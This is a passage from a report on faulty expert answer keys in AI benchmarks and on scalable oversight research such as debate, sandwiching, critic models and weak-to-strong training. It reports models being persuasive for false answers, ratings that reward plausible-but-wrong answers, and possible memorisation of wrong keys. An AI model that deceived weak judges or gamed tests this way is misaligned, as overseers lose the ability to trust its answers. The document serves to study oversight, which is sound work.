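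Famous tests may make the gaps seem to close faster than they do. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles resembling its first two sets. Gemini 3, for instance, used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. If developers train most heavily on well-known kinds of task, models may improve less on similar unpublicised tasks, and annotators could look for failures there. But Burnham pointed out on the Epoch AI podcast that it is hard to write an original test. A developer may already have bought a training environment that closely resembles a secret test.

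## Errors in expert answer keys and the difficulty of grading, 2025 to 2026

The Leipzig mathematicians corrected several of their own answers during testing, which was manageable with 100 questions. Auditors who rechecked Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath in 2025 and 2026 found faults in a much larger share of the questions, although experts had written and reviewed all of them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

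FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tried its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found some of the questions puzzling. It asked experts in both fields to examine the answers and the question writers' reasoning, and also used its own AI tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicting with the answer key for 29% of the text-only questions, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

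FutureHouse blamed the exam's rejection of questions that leading models could answer and its five-minute limit on checking answers. Together, these rules encouraged trick questions, such as one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. Nobody has measured its properties, and theory predicts that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

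Another disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The question writer's explanation accepts that immediate use is best practice, but argues for the key's answer of one hour because that is the official limit. It cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines. FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials, and that the contents of ampoules should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. Settling this required checking which container the rule covers, rather than any rare ability, but a reviewer with five minutes could easily have accepted the citation without looking it up.

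Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When they counted a question as faulty if even one expert dissented, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method, the rate rose to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range. Most of the difference between the two audits therefore comes from how much dissent each required to count an answer as wrong.

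Phan and colleagues pointed out that experts often disagree about complex health topics. This is a reasonable defence of the authors but a weaker defence of the exam, because the exam had asked for questions with one objectively correct answer. If specialists can't agree on the answer, a model shouldn't lose a point for giving one that some of them accept.

A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in two stages, described in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its author's reasoning. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the team's own experts weighed the evidence. They certified 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, and models suggested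 others. Another group of experts then chose the final versions, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The team marked the remaining 689, or 28%, as uncertain.

The 27% figure understates how much of the exam was sound, because many of the repairs only fixed notation or changed the author's reasoning, which has no effect on scores. The repair stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so questions from other fields could be classed as uncertain because nobody had tried to repair them.

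The scores better indicate how many faults mattered. The last two columns of this table cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
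| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the whole exam and 38 on the changed questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the exam, and most other models' scores imply the same share. (These scores cover text-only questions.) The models' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five.

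Some of the gain may be undeserved. Models helped with the audit, and an expert who had seen a model's plausible solution could have adopted it even when it was wrong. Other repairs replaced one defensible answer with another. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of the text the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory requires, though an engineer could fairly prefer the original.

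### FrontierMath

The people who wrote FrontierMath's problems had much more time per problem, and their reviewers were supposed to check correctness. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 5% from a sample of second reviews, but a later Epoch AI post, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, gives the original estimate as 7%.

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for people to go through them before publishing new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

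| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these answer-key errors "small but critical errors". If the writer of a FrontierMath problem drops a sign, for example, a model that gets every step right receives no credit.

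If the early sample was typical of the final set, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of the faults (5% compared with the later audit's 42%), or one in six using the 7% estimate. The comparison is rough, because the test was still growing in 2024 and the later audit may have applied a stricter standard. But these mathematicians probably caught a far smaller share of the faults than the reviewers in the first section's illustration, who caught 80% of wrong keys.

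The error rate in Tier 4 was no higher than in the easier tiers, but the errors there seem to have been harder to fix. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only five of the 128 in the other tiers.

All the models Epoch AI tested scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On the original version, a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored below 60%, unless it happened to match some of the faulty keys. The errors had hidden how close the test was to saturation. In 2025, Epoch AI had combined repeated runs of several models to estimate that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems. Some of the rest probably had no correct answer.

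### Unpublished physics calculations

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that models had failed, which raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did not select its problems this way, and the best model still exposed errors in the experts' solutions.

Specialists in theoretical physics were asked for problems from current research whose answers nobody could guess or look up. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed part of a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem moves a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took a physicist who had co-written the original paper about a day. Before AI agents could help, other specialists would have needed several days.

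GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had failed several more, but when they went back to the contributors, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. The remaining problem, which no model solved, requires finding a differential equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the wording. Most of Astra's apparent failures were errors in the key, as the wrong-key formula predicts for a model this accurate.

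These contributors were checking work close to their own papers, often with code they had already written, and few people seem better placed to get the answers right. Because they had 50 problems between them, haste is a less convincing explanation for errors here than in Humanity's Last Exam.

Physicists often give an answer as a formula, and two correct formulas can look completely different. To make grading simple, Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the variables and asked for numbers. They considered having a language model compare the formulas, but decided that this would add errors. An automated check after the final runs still found two problems with incompletely specified conventions, and the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

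### Judges weaker than the models they grade

Automatic judges can make large errors when grading competition mathematics. Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, on which good models scored around 85% by early 2026. It comes with Omni-Judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is equivalent to the one in the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) cleaned up the problems and compared Omni-Judge with a stronger judge, GPT-5 mini.

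A mathematician first went through the whole set twice. The team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a judge could not grade by comparing final answers, for example because they lacked a picture or asked for a proof. One of these asked for the perimeter of a figure that was not included. GPT-5 replied that it could not work out the perimeter without the figure, and Omni-Judge marked the reply wrong because the expected answer was 23.

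Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems. The two judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In the examined cases where the problem's key and wording were sound, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different.

In one problem, the answer key was a sum of n terms, min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) and so on. The model gave a formula for the total, n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. When n is 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. Omni-Judge rejected the answer because one expression involved rounding and the other didn't. The mathematicians, with help from several models, confirmed that the two are always equal.

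The choice of judge mattered more on harder problems. For one of the five models, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from about three percentage points on the easiest problems to 12 on the hardest. The choice of judge also changed the ranking, since Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini was the judge. With a weak judge, a test can therefore stop distinguishing between models that still differ in ability, and publishers may mistake this for saturation.

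A stronger judge solves much of this problem, even one as small and cheap as GPT-5 mini. But a judge that treats the key as correct, as GPT-5 mini was told to, will repeat the key's mistakes. In 14 of the 100 cases, the mathematicians found a fault in the problem or its key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reverses. GPT-5 gave a general condition that also allows other pairs, such as (9, 2), which works because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 mini marked the answer wrong because it did not match the key, while Omni-Judge marked it right, apparently by luck.

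### Specialist juries for research proofs

A proof has no short final answer to compare, so someone has to read it. In the second batch of First Proof, referees read 39 AI-written proofs for ten unpublished research problems. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the AI systems animal names such as Ocelot and Badger so that the referees would not know which system had written which proof. The referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or unfit to accept. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

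Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to consider whether a specialist could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. This rule is sensible, but referees have to make a prediction about a proof that doesn't exist yet. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* attributes a slight uncertainty in the final scores to answers near the boundary between minor and major revisions.

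Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. The best single system, built by a team at ETH Zurich and other institutions, solved six (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

The referees had to do more than compare proofs with an answer key. One problem was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds. The contributors had only a partial answer, a proof for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The ETH team's system proved the inequality for a different set of values, including one half, one third and one quarter, and part of its result appeared to be new. All three referees thought the proof needed only minor revisions. Another system's proof for the same problem relied on a false lemma that the system attributed to published work, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma.

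On a problem about Möbius bands, three systems gave correct proofs that closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. Two didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background. Referees said that such copying would probably get a human submission rejected, but the organisers had ruled that poor citation alone could not make a correct proof fail. A jury that gave more weight to citation would have scored the same proofs lower.

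If all 30 referees attended both days of the Harvard meeting, they spent about a day and a half of specialist time on each proof. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117, or about $12 per proof. Scientific American notes that reviewing a typical mathematics proof takes half a year or more, so the meeting was fast by comparison. But a developer who wanted to grade thousands of proofs this way would be limited by the supply of referees long before the price of computing.

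### Certifying a key and settling a dispute

A pessimistic reading of these results is that experts can no longer certify hard answer keys by themselves. FrontierMath is the strongest evidence for this. Experts wrote and reviewed its problems, and some problems had a second review, but about two in five were still faulty. The physics contributors also made errors, despite their advantages.

These cases also give some reason for hope, because people could often tell who was right once a model had pointed to a possible error. Epoch AI published a corrected test a month after announcing the flags, and the physics contributors confirmed their mistakes when they looked again. Checking a specific objection is much easier than searching a long solution for an unknown mistake. For example, almost anyone can confirm that the pair (9, 2) belongs in the Omni-MATH key, though few people would have thought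 of it.

Answer keys for easier questions also contain errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. An earlier expert review had settled 34 of these, and Yue and Vance settled 29 of the other 35. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. One question was about how buying an imported entertainment system affects the US economy. According to the key, net exports and GDP both fall, but the models answered that GDP stays the same. An economics student can confirm that the models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

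The hopeful reading seems right for questions with a definite answer that can be checked quickly. It fits other questions less well, because pointing to a possible error doesn't help much when nobody available can judge it. Zhai and colleagues had models, outside experts and their own specialists, and they still left 28% of Humanity's Last Exam unresolved. Some of those questions lacked a necessary assumption or needed expertise the team did not have.

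Experts may also defer to the model. An expert who reads a model's fluent argument that the answer key is wrong is no longer judging independently, and may find it easier to agree than to work through the problem again. The First Proof referees avoided some of this because nobody had told them which proofs to believe.

### Errors that models and experts share

Nearly all of these corrections began with a disagreement between a model's answer and the answer key, but there is no disagreement when the model makes the same mistake as the question's author. A better model that answers such a question correctly will be marked wrong, and using the key in training would reward the mistake.

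Models and experts can make the same mistake because they rely on the same source. In the ampoule question, FutureHouse traced a likely cause to a slide on the California pharmacy board's website that a reader could take to mean the one-hour limit also covers ampoules. AI research tools that found the slide often gave the same wrong answer as the key. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested this more systematically, with 59 questions on which a published text and its official correction give different answers. Five models answered from memory. More than half of their answers matched neither version, but 45% of the rest matched the uncorrected one. On three questions, all five models gave the uncorrected answer, so an expert who had missed the correction would have seen every model agree with the wrong key.

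Models can also learn wrong answers directly from a public test's answer key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions had errors and suggested that models matching the wrong answers might have memorised them.

Agreement between several models is therefore a limited guide to errors in the key. When nearly all models in a large group disagree with the key, the key is usually wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and six of the seven questions were faulty. But smaller groups of models often make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with about 26% expected by chance. Requiring unanimity,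 however, misses many errors. Of 85 MMLU errors that experts had already corrected, all 12 of Yue and Vance's models disagreed with the key on only 34.

*From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical questions, included some that nobody had disputed. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys without knowing how other models had answered. It found fault with 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 tested models had missed, and with none of 60 that all 12 had solved. The second result would be more reassuring if a clinician had done the checking, because a language model probably shares many of the other models' beliefs and is therefore less likely to notice mistakes they have in common. Even a perfect auditor could easily find no faults in a sample of 60 if the true error rate were a few percent.

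The best available check is probably Zhai and colleagues' audit, because outside experts reviewed every question, including those that models had answered "correctly". GPT-5.2 had matched the original key on 14% of the questions the experts later changed, which make up about 26% of the exam. So at most about 4% of the exam's questions had a fault that the experts found and GPT-5.2 had appeared to share. The true figure is probably lower, because some changes only fixed the wording.

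That figure is probably higher for other tests. Humanity's Last Exam rejected most questions where its filter models' answers matched the key, which also removed many where the models gave the same wrong answer as the key. Tests that keep questions with matching answers, such as *TheoPhysEval*, lack this protection. Some *TheoPhysEval* contributors had also used AI tools to help work out their answers.

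## Research on supervising models stronger than the supervisor, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, AI safety researchers were already studying how to judge work you could not have done yourself, the problem a reviewer faces when they can't tell whether a model or an answer key is right. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers miss its mistakes, training can teach it to write answers that look good but are wrong. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried several ways of getting reliable judgments from people or weaker models about work beyond their own ability. Some of these methods could help experts keep checking answers after models surpass them. But most of the evidence comes from questions whose answers somebody already knew, and annotators are finding such questions harder to supply.

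### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins by distinguishing tasks a person can demonstrate from tasks a person can only judge. A person can show a model how to classify a photograph. Hardly anyone could show a simulated robot how to do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has done one. On harder tasks, a person can't judge the result either, because its flaws are too subtle to notice.

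"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed using a second model to point out flaws in the first model's answer. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Training rewards a model only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, telling the truth should be the best way to win.

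"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and another, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to weigh the last unanswered point, without having to think of the passport or compare every destination.

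Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives a reason to think that a weak judge could use this method to judge answers to questions much harder than it could solve alone. In the analysis, a program H takes the person's place and must run quickly, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

- Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class called P.
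- If one model may propose a solution x, H can also settle the problems in NP, such as large sudokus, which are easier to check than to solve. The answer to q is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x exists that H accepts.
- If two models alternate over many turns, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The condition becomes ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …). In words, Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further move, and so on until H finds in her favour.

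Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is counting the primes in a very long list of numbers. There are 82,025 primes among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. They repeat this with the half he picked. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and a judge tests whether it is prime. The judge needs only some addition and one easy check to catch an error in a count of more than a million numbers.

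Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The proof assumes two debaters who always find the best move and a judge who never makes a mistake on the final check. In their one experiment, the judge was a simple classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose six pixels to reveal.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's time by counting how many points in a debate the judge has to inspect. For a class of problems slightly larger than PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so a problem a million times as large as another might need about 20 more inspections, up to a constant factor. Debate would suit Humanity's Last Exam, whose reviewers had about five minutes per question, if real debaters and reviewers behaved as the theory requires.

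### Judges who lack information

The first trials with language were discouraging. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges answer hard reading questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results with models as debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The researchers made the debaters stronger than the judge by letting only the debaters read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words and could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

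For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, a model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The 21 human judges had passed a training and testing phase and spent more than a thousand hours on the study.

| Help for the judge | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 93% | At least 89% |

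People who judged debates did about as well as people who had read the story. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. Training a model to convince a reviewer may therefore make the reviewer's judgments worse, and adding an opponent can reverse the effect.

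But the tool that checked quotations gave judges evidence they could trust completely, which they rarely have. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that in Khan and colleagues' results, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments. A mathematician who can't follow a model's proof already has the full text, so quotations from it would add no information.

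### Judges who lack skill

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with a judge that was less capable than the debaters but had the same information. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, including grade-school mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and GPQA. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges.

Debate beat a single adviser almost everywhere, but the adviser was easy to beat because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A more useful comparison is with a judge who answers the question alone. On reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, although letting the judge read the text worked better still. Results were mixed on text questions where nothing was hidden.

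| Judge | Strength compared with the debaters | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. One value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative cases and conclude that debate helped them little or not at all.

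They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. People who audit answer keys depend on specific objections being easy to check, which often wasn't true for this judge.

Debate did better at limiting the harm from a model that is honestly mistaken. In another version of the experiment, the adviser argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. This is probably worthwhile when checking answer keys, because an expert can recheck a correct key that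 a judge has doubted, while a wrong key that everyone accepts stays in the test.

These experiments do not show what would happen if developers trained models through debate, as Irving and colleagues intended. The Khan and Kenton teams only instructed existing models to argue, and those models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. One later study is encouraging. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and the trained models made judges more accurate.

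### Debate on expert questions

The most demanding test so far used the kind of question that expert annotators write. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 cases from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a larger set of graduate-level questions. In each case, two strong models had given different answers, exactly one of which matched the answer key. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, had to choose the right answer after reading up to five rounds of argument.

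The researchers also tried replacing the debate with a cooperative discussion. The two models look for the premise or step they disagree about, and either may switch to the other's answer. The judge then sees the discussion and its outcome.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
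| The better adviser's own answers | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin would have scored 50%. Although debate looks much better than no help, five rounds of it did not, on average, help the weak judges decide which side to believe on these questions. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they did worse than a coin toss in all four combinations of judge and debaters.

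Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the judge contributed little to that result. The two advisers ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge accepted it. The method is in effect a way for two models to reach a joint answer, and it did slightly worse than always taking the better model's answer. Knowing which model is better, however, normally requires scoring both on a test with a reliable answer key. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. In the part of the study that compared judges of different strength, those of middling or greater ability did about three points better with debate.

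Research on persuasion also gives reason to doubt that lies are harder to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people of true or false answers. When people were unsure, models were equally persuasive either way. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only to people already confident of the truth. In one experiment, arguing for the true answer gave models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

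The people in these conversations heard no opposing model, so the results are closer to the single-adviser experiments than to debate. The results still matter for annotation because the people best protected from a false argument were those who already knew the answer, and a developer short of experts has few such people to use as annotators.

### Sandwiching

Debate experiments measure how often a judge is right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described a broader kind of test called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researcher chooses a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get expert-quality work out of the model without expert help. For instance, they might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot without asking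 a doctor or opening a medical book. Experts are involved only at the end, when they score the result.

These experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts check the results, simulate a future in which no one has the expertise to judge a model's work. If a technique works reliably while experts can still catch its failures, people might trust it later on tasks that no expert can check.

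Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest technique, letting people chat with the model. The vendor Surge AI supplied ten participants for at least $20 an hour. Half answered 100 questions from MMLU with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The rest did the same with the reading questions that Khan and colleagues later used. They had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

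| | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, although the model was unreliable. Participants learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. One technique was to ask about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, so that the model could not just justify its earlier answers.

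The four voters were often too confident. When together they were almost certain of an MMLU answer, they were right 81% of the time, so an answer key made from those answers would have been wrong on nearly one in five questions.

The experiment was easier than real sandwiching. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could find out which techniques worked. The researchers also left out the best performer in each of the two groups because both did better alone than the model did. No expert took part, and the 90% for MMLU is a guess by the test's creators about what a committee of specialists would score.

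Sandwiching also works only while some experts are better than the model. Models have already passed the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond, so sandwiching no longer works on that test. Researchers can move to harder tasks, but they will run into the same shortage of experts that test makers face.

### Models that write critiques

Another way to help a judge is to train a model to find faults that the judge can confirm. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) applied this to summaries. In one example, a model summarized a story about a quiet king named Steve and placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the story's setting, the video game Minecraft.

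People who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws and caught deliberately planted errors 50% more often. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own work, even though their work was harder to criticise. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between recognising a flawed answer and explaining the flaw. A model may therefore be able to tell that an answer is bad without giving the reviewer anything to check.

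McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors hired to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", although most of that data was not code and so fell outside the critics' training.

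Critic models also report bugs that don't exist, which can lead a reviewer to change correct code. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This is the best evidence in this literature that a person who finds fewer errors than a model can still improve on its work. However, these contractors could read code, and a reviewer who could not would have had little basis for rejecting a false alarm.

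Bowman and colleagues describe what to do when a model's critiques become too hard for people to judge. A second model criticises the first model's critiques, and people use its help to train the first model. Each level helps only if judging a critique is easier than judging the thing it criticises.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Debate and critiques are meant to improve human judgments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if a developer trains a strong model on judgments that are still bad. The model might copy its supervisor's mistakes. But if it already understands the task and needs the labels only to learn what people want from it, it could outperform its supervisor.

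To test this without waiting for models that surpass people, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. The small model labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. Its accuracy is the result.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

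The measure of success is the share of the gap that the large model closes:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A large model that only copied its supervisor would recover 0%.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took millions of times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The large models almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

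| Task | Gap recovered with simple training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as inference and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

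Results were worst on the last task, which is the closest to what developers pay raters to do. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models well beyond human ability.

Better training methods helped on some tasks. On the language tasks, rewarding the large model for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In chess, results improved when a small model supervised a medium one, which then supervised a large one. This stepwise training gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

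Later work has looked at when the approach fails. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found on an image-recognition test that the student recovered steadily less of the performance gap as the supervisor got weaker relative to it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that the weak supervisor is one of the main limits. The supervisor has to be fairly accurate on new examples, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student must not train on its labels for too long. If those results hold for human supervisors, cheap annotators can't fully replace expensive ones, and the most useful labels will still come from people close to the model's own level.

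### No supply of hard items

In adversarial collection, the oversight methods help determine the right answer and judge the model's reply, but they don't produce questions that the best model fails. A critic can flag a wrong answer key, a debate can bring out the argument against it, and weak-to-strong training can get more out of labels that contain mistakes.

In the first section's example, the model is right 99% of the time. If critics helped reviewers catch nearly all the wrong keys, most of the remaining apparent failures would be genuine, but writers would still produce fewer than one genuine failure per 100 submissions. Better judging would therefore give the collector cleaner items at the same price, apart from some savings on review.

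Critic models may be able to find failures in existing work, as those of McAleese and colleagues did in the "flawless" data. A developer could search millions of real conversations this way without hiring anyone to write questions. The search would find only mistakes that the critic can recognise and a person can confirm, so it would work worst on the hardest subjects.

Weak-to-strong training does not directly help with testing. A student that ignores its supervisor's mistakes is a better model, but a test can only score it against the answer key, which contains those mistakes.

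### Oversight research needs expert keys too

Researchers can test whether debate leads a judge to the correct answer only if they already know that answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a basic difficulty of the field, because the tasks that need scalable oversight are by definition ones people struggle to evaluate, so it is hard to verify that a method works on them. Researchers work around this problem by using questions that experts have already answered. Kenton and colleagues took questions from GPQA and MMLU, and Jiang and colleagues used the answer keys of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both to choose their 620 cases and to score them.

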